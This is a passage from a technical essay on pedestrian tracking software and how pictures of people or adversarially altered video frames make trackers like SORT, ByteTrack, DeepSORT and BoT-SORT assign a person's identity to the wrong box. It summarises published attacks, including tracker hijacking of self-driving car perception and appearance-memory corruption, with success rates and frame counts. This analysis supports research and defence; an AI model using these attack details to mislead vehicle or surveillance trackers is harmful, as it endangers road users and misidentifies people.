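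ByteTrack also checks whether the low-score boxes its tracker used were real people. Clearly more of these were true than false, even in videos where most low-score boxes were false. This is a good argument for the rule in ordinary footage. But the result is an average over whole videos, and a badly placed picture can cause the same error repeatedly.

ByteTrack ranked first on the MOT17 test at the time, with a HOTA score of 63.1. Later trackers have overtaken it, though many still use its two rounds of matching.

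### Ghost tracks

A false positive can also get a number of its own, which Stadler and Beyerer call a ghost track in *An Improved Association Pipeline for Multi-Person Tracking* (2023). Unlike identity capture, which takes a real person's number, a ghost track adds a person who does not exist. A poster with its own ghost track is less likely to capture a passer-by's number. To avoid ghost tracks, ByteTrack doesn't let low-score boxes start tracks, so a weakly detected picture is left without a number of its own.

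Stadler and Beyerer argue that with a decent detector most false positives are duplicate boxes on people the tracker already follows. Their tracker therefore does not start a track from a box whose IoU with an existing track exceeds 0.55. This raised HOTA from 71.1 to 71.5 on their MOT17 validation videos, while lengthening probation from one frame to three did not help. The rule also prevents a poster from getting its own track if the detector first finds it while a person is within about 17 pixels of it.

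Older studies of detectors describe false positives differently. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorts 402 false positives by hand into eleven groups. *WiderPerson* (2019) reports that among the highest-scoring detections, boxes on background were more common than badly placed boxes on people. Detectors have changed since then, so these studies do not refute Stadler and Beyerer, but they are a reason not to treat duplicates as the whole problem.

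They also criticise ByteTrack for always preferring high-score boxes, even when a low-score box fits much better. Their alternative considers all boxes together, but requires an IoU of at least 0.81 for a low-score box and multiplies the cost of such a match by 3.42. Validation HOTA rose from 71.2 to 71.5.

For a picture with a score of 0.4, the stricter overlap requirement reduces the capture distance from 20 pixels to about 6. The example above is still within that limit, because the predicted box is never more than 5.8 pixels from the picture. The person's detection is also no longer matched first. If overlap alone set the costs, the matching cost in frame 6 would be 0.40 for the picture and 0.50 for the person, so five missed frames would be enough for the person to lose the identity permanently. In the actual tracker, appearance has four fifths of the weight in the cost of a high-score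 match, so the result would depend mostly on how well the person still resembled the track.

Their method also lets low-score boxes continue lost tracks, which ByteTrack does not do. This helps with people who stay partly hidden for a long time. It would also let a low-score box on a picture continue a person's lost track when the track's predicted position passes over the picture, or resume a track already attached to the picture after a missed frame.

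### How benchmarks count pictures

The scores in this section come mainly from MOT17, whose scoring rules exclude most boxes on pictures of people. In *MOT16*, Milan, Leal-Taixé and colleagues (2016) tell annotators to label photographs, drawings, mannequins and reflections as distractors or reflections. Before scoring, the evaluation removes every tracker box that overlaps one of them by more than 50%. *MOTChallenge* (2020) gives the same target definition and exclusion for both MOT16 and MOT17.

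Milan and colleagues sensibly do not want to penalise a tracker for correctly following the boxes it receives, and a detector is likely to fire on these objects. But the rule makes no exception for a track that was on a person a moment earlier. If number 7 moves from a passer-by to an annotated photograph, its boxes there do not count as false positives. If the detector never finds the person again, the only trace of the error is a series of missed detections.

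The measured gains from ByteTrack's low-score rule therefore include the people it recovers but leave out much of the harm it could do with pictures. The view that most false positives are duplicates has the same limitation, since a benchmark that removes boxes on pictures cannot show how common those boxes are. In the DeepSORT result on MOT16, longer coasting added more than 4,000 false positives. Boxes on annotated pictures cannot explain that increase because the benchmark removes them, so the static objects involved were probably something else.

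Other benchmarks are less lenient. *MOT20* (2020) describes a dataset of very crowded scenes, where the evaluation removes a box only if the overlap exceeds 75%. On the forum of the *ECCV DeeperAction Challenge* (2022), the organisers of SportsMOT, a dataset for tracking players, said that boxes on spectators count as false positives. They considered learning to ignore distractors part of the task, but thought current detectors were already good enough at it. Spectators are real people, though, so this is little evidence about posters.

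MOT16 could be used for a first count of identity captures. Its annotations contain 8,238 distractor boxes and 948 reflection boxes, against 292,733 pedestrian boxes. One indoor training video averages three distractors per frame. The annotations for the seven training videos are public and contain 3,571 distractor boxes. A researcher could run ByteTrack on these videos and count the tracks that move from a pedestrian to a distractor and stay there. The distractor label also covers mannequins and people behind glass, so the researcher would first have to pick out the pictures by eye.

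## False boxes injected into video: how few frames are enough

An identity capture begins when the tracker adds a box on something else to a person's track. Several research groups have caused this on purpose by altering recorded video. They use adversarial examples, which are images that a program has changed to make a neural network commit a particular mistake. The attacker controls when the detector loses the real object, where a false box appears and how long it stays, so these experiments isolate the effect of a false box far better than ordinary footage can.

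### One false box in place of the real one

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these attacks, tracker hijacking, which targets the software of self-driving cars. The attack alters a small patch on the back of a car until the detector drops the car's real box and returns a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches this displaced box to the car's track, and the Kalman filter treats the jump as movement and gives the track a false velocity.

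The program moves the false box as far in the chosen direction as it can while the tracker would still accept the match. When the attack stops and the real box returns, the track may already be too far away to match it. The track then keeps moving in the wrong direction, and the car gets a new number once its new track has passed probation. Jia and colleagues describe how an attack could make a parked car seem to pull out into the road, which might cause an emergency stop, or make a car ahead seem to leave the road, which might cause a crash.

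The SORT example shows why a few frames can be enough. Suppose a person is at position 4 in frame 1, and the track correctly predicts this and has a velocity of 4 pixels per frame. With boxes 60 pixels wide and a minimum IoU of 0.3, the attacker can put the false box up to 32 pixels away, at −28. With the simplified gains of 0.5 for position and 0.1 for velocity, the filter corrects the position to −12 and the velocity to 0.8, so the next prediction is −11.2. The person is now at 8, 19.2 pixels from the prediction, which is close enough to get the track back if the false box disappeared.

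A second false box, at −43.2, moves the following prediction to −29.6. By then the person is at 12. The gap of 41.6 pixels is wider than the capture distance, so the tracker can no longer match the person to the track. Two frames are also enough with the gains from SORT's code.

Jia and colleagues found much the same on real video. They used 20 driving clips at 30 frames per second, half with a parked target and half with a moving one. Their tracker combined the YOLOv3 detector with IoU, the Hungarian algorithm and a Kalman filter. It started a new track after 6 detections and kept a lost track for 60 frames. On average, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames, and with three it succeeded almost every time. A single frame was enough in 50% of cases at one noise setting of the Kalman filter, and in 30% at another that gave the detections more weight.

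The attack was easier on parked cars. From the moving camera car, a parked car appears to drift away from the road ahead, so a box displaced towards the road opposes its track's velocity more strongly. Jia and colleagues note that a track shifts the most when it is pushed against its existing direction of movement. A picture that someone has just walked past is behind them, so it pulls their track against their movement.

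An attack counted as successful if the real box no longer matched any existing track once the attack stopped. The frame count included only frames in which the patch had fooled the detector. The result therefore measures how few false boxes it takes to mislead the tracker, not how hard those boxes are to produce.

### Why hiding the object takes longer

An attacker could also just hide the car from the detector, but the track then continues along its old path and usually picks the car up again when it reappears. With a lifetime of 60 frames, the attacker has to hide the car for two seconds to be sure of ending the track. Jia and colleagues tested shorter attacks of this kind, which succeeded at most about 25% of the time. They succeeded when the camera car changed direction while the target was missing, which made the target reappear away from its predicted position.

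They translate the 60 frames into a required success rate of 59/60, or 98.3% per frame. That understates how reliable the attack must be. If frames are independent, a patch that works in 98.3% of them has a 36% chance of working 60 times in a row. A patch that works in 70% of frames, about the success rate in the road tests they cite, has a 34% chance of working in three consecutive frames and less than a one in a billion chance of working in 60.

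The figure of 60 comes from the tracker's lifetime setting, which varies between trackers. Jia and colleagues also tried a lifetime of 5 frames, and hiding the car for 5 frames was then enough to end its track. When a track ends this way, its number disappears and is not passed to another object. A longer lifetime helps against hiding, but not against a false box that matches the track immediately.

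### Later doubts about the patch

Jia and colleagues altered only recorded video. They expected printed patches to work as well, but left testing them to future work. Their co-author Qi Alfred Chen later contributed to two papers that raise doubts about that expectation.

The first, *WIP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), points out that the original study never evaluated how well its method produced the patches. That method tries to improve the sum of two scores, one for erasing the real box and one for creating the false one. *WIP* found that progress on one goal tends to block the other, and its own method works on one goal at a time. In ten clips, with two altered frames and a different patch in each, it succeeded 90% of the time against YOLOv3 and 80% against the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

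A year later, *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original attack, this time requiring the patch to produce the false box. The attack succeeded in 24.8% of cases on three detectors and in 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. When the program gave too much weight to erasing the car, the car's box just disappeared. Too much weight on the false box either changed nothing or made the detector return several boxes.

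The improved attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases, using 2.8 frames on average, across four detectors and four trackers, including ByteTrack and BoT-SORT. With printed patches on a real car, it worked in 77.5% of the videos. In a separate digital comparison, the success rate rose from 20% with the patch at a random place on the back of the car to 85% with the patch at a calculated place.

These papers weaken the claim that the 2019 method could easily produce the false box. The tracker still loses the car after two or three such boxes, whichever method creates them.

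One of the four trackers, StrongSORT, was slightly harder to hijack than ByteTrack or BoT-SORT. Ma and colleagues think this is because its Kalman filter gives less weight to detections with low confidence scores. That would also reduce the effect of a picture that the detector gives a low score, but not of a photograph that scores as high as a real person.

### Four false boxes for every person

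*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested on MOT17 and MOT20 whether the same thing happens with pedestrians as with cars. The attack erases each person's box and puts four smaller ones around its original position. It changes the whole image, by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel when the tracker is SORT or ByteTrack.

One of the four false boxes continues the person's existing track, and the other three start new tracks. When the attack ends and the real box returns, the tracker can match it to any of the four tracks. If each match is equally likely, the person gets a new ID number three times out of four. In CenterTrack, which predicts movement with a neural network and has no Kalman filter, the measured rate was 74%.

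Zhou and colleagues compared their attack with three others. They divided the videos into clips of 30 frames, attacked each clip once, and counted how many people's ID numbers had changed shortly afterwards. The table gives the results for MOT17.

| Attack | SORT, 3 frames | ByteTrack, 3 frames | CenterTrack, 1 frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide each person | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Create many tiny false boxes | 8.5% | 51.2% | 6.3% |
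| Replace each box with one displaced box (hijacking) | 68.0% | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Replace each box with four false boxes (F&F) | 78.3% | 85.0% | 74.4% |

Of these attacks, hijacking is the most like a poster beside a walkway, because it places one false box near each person. Hiding people for three frames changed about 4% of the identity numbers in SORT, while hiding them and adding one displaced box for each person changed 68%, so the false boxes caused the extra changes. Hijacking was less effective in the denser crowds of MOT20, where it changed 59% in SORT and 58% in ByteTrack. The changes needed for neighbouring people conflicted, and duplicate removal deleted some of the crowded false boxes.

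The test also supports the size limits worked out for SORT. Zhou and colleagues tried false boxes 40% as wide and tall as the person's real box, which gives an IoU of 0.16. ByteTrack accepted matches with an IoU as low as 0.1 in this experiment, and between 88% and 95% of people changed ID numbers. In SORT, which required an IoU of at least 0.3, only 12% to 24% did.

Probation made little difference. SORT and ByteTrack had a one-frame probation period in this test, and the four-box attack became much more effective once it lasted two frames. By then the new tracks were established and could be matched to the returning person in place of the original track.

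Zhou and colleagues suggest that a tracker could watch for sudden changes in the number of detections. This could expose an attack that turns every box into four. It would be less useful against a poster, because the total stays the same when a picture's box appears as a person's box disappears.

Like most tracking measures, the count does not record what happened to people's old ID numbers. The attack is designed so that one of the false boxes carries the number, but all the false boxes disappear when the attack ends. The test measures how often people lose their numbers, but it cannot show how long a lasting decoy would keep one.

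### When the tracker also compares appearance

Zhou and colleagues expected their attack to be weaker against trackers that use re-identification. In *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack*, they tested FairMOT, which stores a running average of each person's appearance, as BoT-SORT does. A factor β sets how much of the old average remains after each match. All the tests below used three altered frames from MOT17.

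| β | Attack | People with a changed number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (default) | false boxes only | 4.65% |
| 0.5 | false boxes only | 58.25% |
| 0.9 (default) | false boxes that also imitate the person's appearance vector | 51.14% |

After three wrong matches with β at 0.9, 73% of the stored average still comes from before the attack (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). With β at 0.5, only 12.5% does. The higher β keeps the old track similar to the real person, so it can still be the best match when the person's box returns.

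This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a tracker can use appearance to return an identity to the right person. But the wrong matches lasted only three frames, and a picture on a wall can stay in view much longer. If the tracker matched a track to a picture for 20 frames, the older appearance would make up 12% of the average even with β at 0.9, about the same as after three frames with β at 0.5. However, the false boxes in this test overlapped the person and so contained much of the same clothing. A poster usually shows someone else, so the tracker might reject it at the first match.

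### Floods of false boxes in a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested whether SORT's newer successors handle a bad detector better. They ran SORT, DeepSORT, StrongSORT and OC-SORT, which repairs its filter after a gap, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their attack altered 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps so that the detector produced as many boxes as possible.

With YOLOv3, the four trackers' HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17, so neither appearance vectors nor a better motion model helped much. In the worst case, MOTA fell to −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object. The newer YOLOv4 produced fewer but larger false boxes, and HOTA fell to 25–27.

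This experiment tests floods of false boxes, whereas a poster adds a single box that stays in one place. Wu and colleagues also report overall scores and do not count how often a false box inherited a real object's identity number. HOTA falls when a detector fills the image with false boxes, even if every real object keeps its identity.

A second version of the attack adds one fixed pattern of noise to every frame, so the attacker does not have to calculate a new pattern each time. The detectors mostly labelled the resulting boxes as birds or chairs, and a tracker that follows only vehicles would discard many of them before matching. In a tracker that follows people, a photograph of a person is not discarded at this step, because the detector labels its box as a person.

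### Trackers without a separate association step

All the trackers discussed so far compare boxes in a separate step, and this is where a false box causes errors. The end-to-end trackers mentioned at the beginning have no such step. In MOTR and its successors, a vector called a track query represents each object. The network updates this vector in every frame and passes it on to the next, so the identity stays inside the network. An attacker therefore has no Kalman filter to corrupt and no minimum IoU to aim for.

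*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks on five of these trackers, each of which alters a single frame. The first, flooding, creates many convincing false tracks, whose queries push out the real ones because the network can carry only a limited number. The second corrupts the network's memory by making each person's current vector as different as possible from the previous one. The table gives the HOTA scores on MOT17, along with results for the two older attacks.

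| Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | F&F | Flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 39.3 | 46.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

In one example with MeMOTR, a single altered frame made the tracker drop every person in view. It did not start tracking people again until 15 frames later, even though the frames in between were clean. MeMOTR has no separate association step, so a tracker without one can still lose identities after a brief disturbance.

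Hijacking, one of the older attacks, lowered MOTR's score by 12.6 points, almost as much as the new attacks did. It lowered MOTRv2's score by only 3.7 points, and by just 1.3 on the crowded videos of MOT20. These results only partly support Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that the older attacks do not work against these trackers because they have no Kalman filter to exploit.

One part of the flooding attack, which Bouzidi and colleagues call identity siphoning, comes close to identity capture. It makes the vectors of false objects resemble those of people tracked in the previous frame, so that a false object appears to be one of them. Leaving it out weakened flooding by less than two points on CO-MOT and MeMOTR and slightly strengthened it on Samba, so most of the damage came from other parts of the attack, such as the number of false tracks. A single poster, by contrast, would take up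 only one query. The experiment shows that these trackers can lose identities easily, but it is weak evidence that a false person would inherit one.

### From altered pixels to a picture on a wall

The attackers in these experiments have a level of access to the camera system that few people would have to a working one. They can change the pixels after the camera has recorded them, and they know the weights of the detector or, for the end-to-end trackers, of the whole network. Jia and colleagues' program also uses the tracker to decide where to put the false box.

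The alterations are also fragile. When Bouzidi and colleagues slightly blurred the images after the memory attack, MeMOTR's score recovered from 41.6 to 57.1. They also tested alterations calculated for one tracker on another, this time altering three frames. MeMOTR's score fell to 29.1 with alterations made for MeMOTR itself, but stayed at 55 or above with those made for the other four trackers.

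An ordinary photograph of a person doesn't need this precision, and a slight blur or a different detector may make little difference. The photograph effortlessly produces a convincing box in the wrong place, which was difficult to do with the 2019 attack.

The hijacking and F&F attacks erase the real person's box in the same frames where they add false ones. But a photograph cannot make the detector miss a real person at the right moment. On a street, the real box would disappear only through an occlusion, duplicate removal or a detector error. None of the experiments measured how often that happens beside a picture, so their success rates cannot be used to estimate how often a poster would capture an identity.

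A poster also stays in place, while the attackers' false boxes disappear. In the SORT example, one false box at −28 left the track's next prediction at −11.2, and the person, at 8, could still recover the track because the false box was gone. If the box at −28 belongs to a poster, it is still there in the next frame, 16.8 pixels from the prediction. The person is 19.2 pixels away, so SORT keeps the track on the poster. A single missed detection is therefore enough with a poster at this distance, whereas an attacker whose false boxes vanish needs two frames here to push the track out of the person's reach.

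## DeepSORT and BoT-SORT: why comparing appearance may not return the identity

In the captures worked out for SORT and ByteTrack, the tracker links boxes by position alone. A tracker that also compares appearance should be able to reject a match between a person and a poster, because their clothes, hair and build usually differ. Whether this protects the person's identity depends on when the tracker compares appearance and what it stores afterwards. DeepSORT and BoT-SORT are good test cases because their rules are public and they store appearance in different ways.

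### DeepSORT's last round

DeepSORT first tries to match established tracks by appearance. Its cost formula can combine position and appearance, but Wojke and colleagues gave position zero weight in their experiments. To match a track, a box must pass two tests. Its appearance distance must be within a limit, which is 0.2 by default in *deep_sort_app.py* in a copy of the DeepSORT code for the Robot Operating System (ROS), and it must pass a motion gate, which excludes boxes too far from the track's predicted position.

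DeepSORT requires a match to pass both the appearance limit and the motion gate only in its first round, though the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes both as always required. A second round compares the leftover boxes with tentative tracks and with confirmed tracks that were matched in the previous frame but not yet in this one. In ROS's *tracker.py*, this round uses only overlap, with a minimum IoU of 0.3.

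Wojke and colleagues added the round to handle sudden changes in appearance, such as when a static part of the scene partly hides a person. A cardboard figure can hide someone passing behind it in this way, but the leftover box may be on the figure instead of the person.

In the walk from the SORT example, only the poster's box remains from frame 1 to frame 5. The three appearance distances used here are assumptions. The distance between the person and the poster figure is 0.6. The poster hardly changes between frames, so its distance from its own earlier vector is 0.01. The person's arms and legs move, so the person's distance from the most similar stored vector is 0.05.

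| Frame | Boxes left | Poster's distance from the track | Person's distance from the track | Round that makes the match | Matched box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | poster | 0.60 | – | overlap | poster |
| 2 to 5 | poster | 0.01 | – | appearance | poster |
| 6 | both | 0.01 | 0.05 | appearance | poster |

In frame 1, the poster fails the appearance test. The track had a match in frame 0, so it is still eligible for the overlap test, which the poster passes with an IoU of 0.76. ROS's *track.py* adds the vector of every matched box to the track's stored set, whichever round made the match. From frame 2 on, the set contains a vector of the poster, so the poster easily passes the appearance test.

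By frame 6 the person is visible again. With the simplified gains, SORT returned the track to the person at this point because their box was slightly closer to the prediction than the poster's. Comparing appearance makes the result worse here, because DeepSORT gives position no weight in its cost and so keeps the track on the poster.

The margin of 0.04 is small enough that image noise could reverse the order in some frames. However, the two boxes share 48 of their 60 pixels of width in frame 6. If the figure is in front, it fills most of the person's box, so the person's vector may match the stored ones less well than assumed here.

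The same rule makes a single missed detection riskier. In SORT, with the simplified gains and a walking speed of 4 pixels per frame, one miss caused a capture only if the person was between 20 and 32 pixels past the poster. In DeepSORT, one miss lets the overlap round add the poster's vector at any distance up to 32 pixels. In the next frame, the poster has a lower appearance distance than the person, so it keeps the track if it also passes the motion gate.

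### A short chance to recover

The person's unmatched box in frame 6 starts a new track, which is on probation in frames 7 and 8. During those two frames the old track can still return to the person, because the tracker matches established tracks first and the old track's stored set still contains the person's vectors. If the detector misses the poster in frame 7, the person's box is the best one left, and the tracker assigns it to the old track.

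The new track is also established from frame 9 on. If the poster's box is missing in one of these frames, both tracks can match the person's box. The new track usually has the lower distance because it contains a view of the person from the previous frame, while the old track's latest view of the person is from frame 0.

Even if the track returns to the person in frame 7, it still contains the poster's vectors. The smallest-distance rule uses only the closest stored vector, so a single wrong vector has as much influence as a right one. If the poster's box reappears in frame 8 and is still within the motion gate, its distance is again 0.01, and the track goes back to the poster while the person is in full view.

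How long the wrong vector stays depends on the limit on stored vectors. With a limit of 100, the tracker removes it after another 100 matches, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. The example command in *Deep SORT*, the project's code page, sets this limit, but the code's default is no limit, so the vector stays as long as the track does. An unlimited set also keeps all of the person's vectors, but these are little use once the person has walked beyond the motion gate.

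### When DeepSORT's comparison does prevent capture

An established track can enter the overlap round only in its first frame without a match. After that, a box has to pass the appearance test to match the track. In the earlier example of someone who stops behind a pillar, SORT with a long track lifetime would match the person's coasting track to the poster, but DeepSORT would reject the poster's box unless the picture resembled the person.

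Appearance also helps when the detector finds the person in every frame. The appearance round comes first, so the tracker can match the person's track to their own box even if a poster is closer to the predicted position. If the poster already has an established track, the vectors stored in that track are almost identical to the vector from the poster's new box, so the tracker will normally match the two before the overlap round begins.

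These rules make the pillar example a less likely explanation for the false boxes that Wojke and colleagues saw joining real people's trajectories. A false box could instead join a track in the overlap round while the person's own box is missing, which would add its vector to the track's stored set. If the detector then stops detecting the object that produced the false box, the track can survive for up to 30 frames, and the next false box there can match the stored vector. Occasional detections are therefore enough to keep the same identity number, whereas the original SORT would delete the track after two missed frames. This explanation fits the sporadic detections and the stable, stationary tracks they describe, but they did not report which round made the matches.

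### BoT-SORT takes the smaller distance

BoT-SORT builds on ByteTrack and also has two rounds. In its high-score round, Aharon and colleagues combine position and appearance as follows:

appearance cost = half the cosine distance, if that distance is below 0.25 and the IoU is above 0.5; otherwise 1

final cost = the smaller of (1 − IoU) and the appearance cost

The final cost of a match is the smaller of its position cost and its appearance cost, so comparing appearance can lower the final cost but never raise it. The tracker rejects a match if the final cost is above 0.8. In frame 1 of the example, the poster's IoU with the predicted box is 0.76, which gives a position cost of 0.24. If the poster looks nothing like the person, its appearance cost is 1. The final cost is still 0.24, so the tracker accepts the poster just as it would without comparing appearance.

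If the person and the poster are both visible, comparing appearance can still favor the person, because a close resemblance to the track's running average can give the person's box a lower matching cost than the poster's. This depends on the average still resembling the person, and every match with a high-scoring detection of the poster changes it.

The next table shows how quickly the average loses the person's appearance, assuming the person's and the poster's vectors are a distance of 1 apart and don't change from frame to frame.

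| Matches with the poster | Share from before the capture | Distance from the person | Distance from the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 39% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 22 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.01 |

After seven matches, less than a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, the average is closer to the poster than to the person. The person's distance from the average has passed the limit of 0.25, so their resemblance no longer counts. If the poster figure looks more like the person, with a distance of 0.5 between their vectors, the person stays within the limit for ten matches, but the poster comes within it after four.

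In the SORT example, the person reappears in frame 6, after the track has been matched to the poster five times. If BoT-SORT's filter had made the same predictions, the person's appearance cost would be 0.09. The poster's appearance would not count, and its position cost would be 0.19, so the person would get the track back. With the gains from the SORT code, SORT left the track on the poster, but BoT-SORT would still return it to the person. The objection is therefore right that comparing appearance returns the identity in this example.

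The outcome changes if duplicate removal leaves only the poster's box for nine frames, as it did with a threshold of 0.5. The predicted position is then 3.5 and the person is at 20. The person's appearance no longer counts, so their cost is the position cost of 0.43. The poster now resembles the running average closely enough that its appearance cost is 0.08, and it keeps the track. The contaminated average decides the outcome in this case, because without the nine wrong updates the poster's cost would have been 0.11, from position alone, and a person at an appearance distance of 0.1 would have won with a cost of 0.05.

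### A clean record can be useless too

BoT-SORT updates a track's average appearance only with high-confidence detections, so a picture detected with a score of 0.4 leaves the average unchanged. The picture can still capture the track in the matching round for low-score detections, which uses only box overlap.

The person's appearance then remains on record, but BoT-SORT considers it only when the IoU is above 0.5. For boxes 60 pixels wide, the person must be within 20 pixels of the prediction. In frame 11 of the ByteTrack example, the person was about 43 pixels away, too far for a match by position. With the same predictions, even a perfect resemblance would not help in BoT-SORT, because that distance is also well beyond the 20-pixel limit for considering appearance.

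Aharon and colleagues suggest that appearance could help with large displacements and long occlusions. The proximity limit is meant to avoid matches between people who merely look alike, but it greatly reduces that potential benefit. The limit is sensible in a crowd, but it also prevents the tracker from searching the rest of the image for a person whose track has stayed on a poster.

Current software largely follows these rules. Ultralytics still takes the smaller of the two distances and uses the same 0.9 average, but it compares appearance only if the user turns re-identification on. An operator who selects BoT-SORT may therefore not be comparing appearance. When re-identification is on, the vectors can come from the detector's features instead of a separate re-identification network.

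### Why the number does not come back

Re-identification is supposed to recover people after a gap by giving a lost track's number to a similar-looking person who appears in a plausible place. This does not apply to a captured track, which has a match in every frame and so is never lost.

*BotSort*, BoxMOT's version of BoT-SORT, matches active tracks as well as lost ones to the high-score boxes in a single assignment. The captured track is therefore a candidate when the person reappears. But it can take only one box per frame, and the poster's box is almost exactly at the track's predicted position and increasingly resembles its stored appearance, so the tracker would have to give up a nearly perfect match for a worse one to return the number to the person.

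The person also has a new track by then, with an up-to-date position, velocity and appearance. Keeping the old track on the poster and the new one on the person gives the lowest total assignment cost. Neither tracker checks whether one active track now has another's earlier appearance.

If the detector later loses the poster, the old track becomes lost. By then the person may be far away, and the track's appearance may be mostly the poster's. The order of matching in DeepSORT is another obstacle, because the code in ROS considers the most recently matched tracks first, so the person's new track comes before the old one. When the detector finds the poster again, re-identification could then help the tracker return the old number to the poster.

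### BankTweak: corrupting stored appearance on purpose

*BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows experimentally that wrong vectors can make two people permanently exchange numbers. The attack makes small changes to the pixels in five frames, which alter the vectors that the re-identification network produces. It doesn't move the people's boxes or add false ones.

In the table, person A has track 1 and person B has track 2. A dummy vector is one that resembles neither person.

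| Altered frame | Vector from A's box | Vector from B's box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's dummy | B's dummy | Overlap keeps both people on their tracks, and each track stores a dummy |
| 2 | resembles B | B's dummy | Track 1 stores a vector that resembles B |
| 3 | A's dummy | resembles A | Track 2 stores a vector that resembles A |
| 4 | B's dummy | unaltered | The tracks swap, and track 1 stores a real vector of B |
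| 5 | unaltered | A's dummy | The tracks stay swapped, and track 2 stores a real vector of A |

The first frame uses the same opening as the poster. The dummies fail the appearance test, but the overlap round accepts the boxes anyway, and the tracker stores their vectors. In frame 4, A's box matches the dummy in track 2, and B's real appearance matches the vector stored in track 1 two frames earlier, each at a distance of about 0.07. If the people kept their own tracks, the distances would be 0.02 for B and 0.9 for A. The Hungarian algorithm minimises the total distance, so it swaps them. After frame 5, each track contains a recent, real vector of the other person, and the swap lasts without further changes.

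Shin and colleagues tested the attack on 30-frame clips from MOT17 and MOT20 and left the attacked frames out of the scores. The table gives IDF1, a score out of 100 that measures how consistently each person keeps the same ID number. F&F is the earlier attack that surrounds each person with four false boxes.

| Tracker | Videos | No attack | F&F | BankTweak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | MOT17 | 79.8 | 72.0 | 58.0 |
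| StrongSORT | MOT17 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 61.8 |
| MOTDT | MOT17 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 57.8 |
| DeepSORT | MOT20 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
| StrongSORT | MOT20 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 69.4 |
| MOTDT | MOT20 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 66.1 |

For DeepSORT on MOT17, identity switches rose from 173 to 877. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) had already exploited the way trackers update their tracks and concluded that the re-identification part was vulnerable.

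These scores come from conditions that suit BankTweak. Shin and colleagues widened the trackers' motion gates to the maximum, which weakens attacks that displace boxes but lets BankTweak swap people who are far apart. They found that BankTweak works better as the gate widens. The attacker must also know the detector and the re-identification network and intercept the video. As with the earlier attacks, the drop in IDF1 is not an estimate of a poster's effect.

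Some of Shin and colleagues' results support the objection. A simpler attack that makes A and B look like each other for one frame fails, because both tracks still contain vectors of the right person and both people get their original numbers back in the next frame. When they left out the last two steps of BankTweak, DeepSORT's IDF1 fell only from 79.8 to 77.5. Wrong vectors did little harm as long as each person's box still matched their own track better. A poster is different because it gives the wrong vector a permanent, almost perfect match in the scene, while the person's box may be missing.

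### Refusing matches that look wrong

The most direct defence is to veto any match whose appearance distance is too large, however well the boxes overlap. In the running example, the tracker would reject the match with the poster in frame 1, and the person's track would coast. If its velocity were correct, the track would be exactly at the person's position when their box returned in frame 6. The poster's unmatched box would start a new track, which would help stop the poster from capturing the identities of later passers-by.

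If DeepSORT also applied its limit of 0.2 to established tracks in the overlap round, it could lose track of people whose appearance changes suddenly. When someone walks from shade into bright sun, their vector might be more than 0.2 from every stored one. The old track would stop, and the person would continue under a new number. A gradual change would be safer, since each new view only has to resemble one of the earlier ones.

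A partial occlusion could change a person's track number twice. While a pillar hides half of the person, the visible half may look different enough that the tracker starts a new track. When the whole person reappears, their appearance may be too far from the new track but close to the old one, so the tracker assigns them to the old track again. This would count as two identity switches, even though the person never left the image.

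Aharon and colleagues compared several ways of using appearance in the high-score round on their MOT17 validation videos, which gives a rough idea of how much is lost.

| What sets the cost of a match | HOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 69.1 | 81.5 |
| Appearance only | 62.4 | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum, as in the tracker JDE | 68.2 | 80.1 |
| Appearance, with distant boxes excluded | 68.7 | 81.0 |
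| Smaller of position and appearance, with distant boxes excluded | 69.2 | 82.1 |

The fourth rule is the closest to a veto, because a good position cannot make up for a poor resemblance. It scores 0.5 points lower on HOTA and 1.1 lower on IDF1 than BoT-SORT's own rule, which seems a small enough loss to accept where pictures of people are common. A strict limit of 0.25 on every match could lower the scores further. The comparison also leaves out most of the possible benefit, since MOT17's evaluation removes most boxes on pictures.

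The veto would have to cover low-score boxes to stop a picture that is detected as a person with low confidence. It would do more harm there, as shown by the extra identity switches in Zhang and colleagues' test of ByteTrack's low-score round.

### Changing what the tracker stores

Another defence is to accept the doubtful match but not store its vector. DeepSORT could do this by storing vectors only from the appearance round. The track would still move to the poster in frame 1 and stay there by overlap while the person was missing. But in frame 6 the person would have a distance of 0.05 and the poster 0.6, so the track would return to the person if they reappeared within the motion gate. The capture would then last five frames instead of persisting.

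However, the tracker would then be slow to adapt to a real change in appearance. After someone walked into the sun, their track could continue by overlap, but its stored vectors would all be from the shade. If the detector missed the person once, their track couldn't be matched by overlap in the next frame, and the appearance test would reject them. They would lose their number after an interruption that DeepSORT normally handles well.

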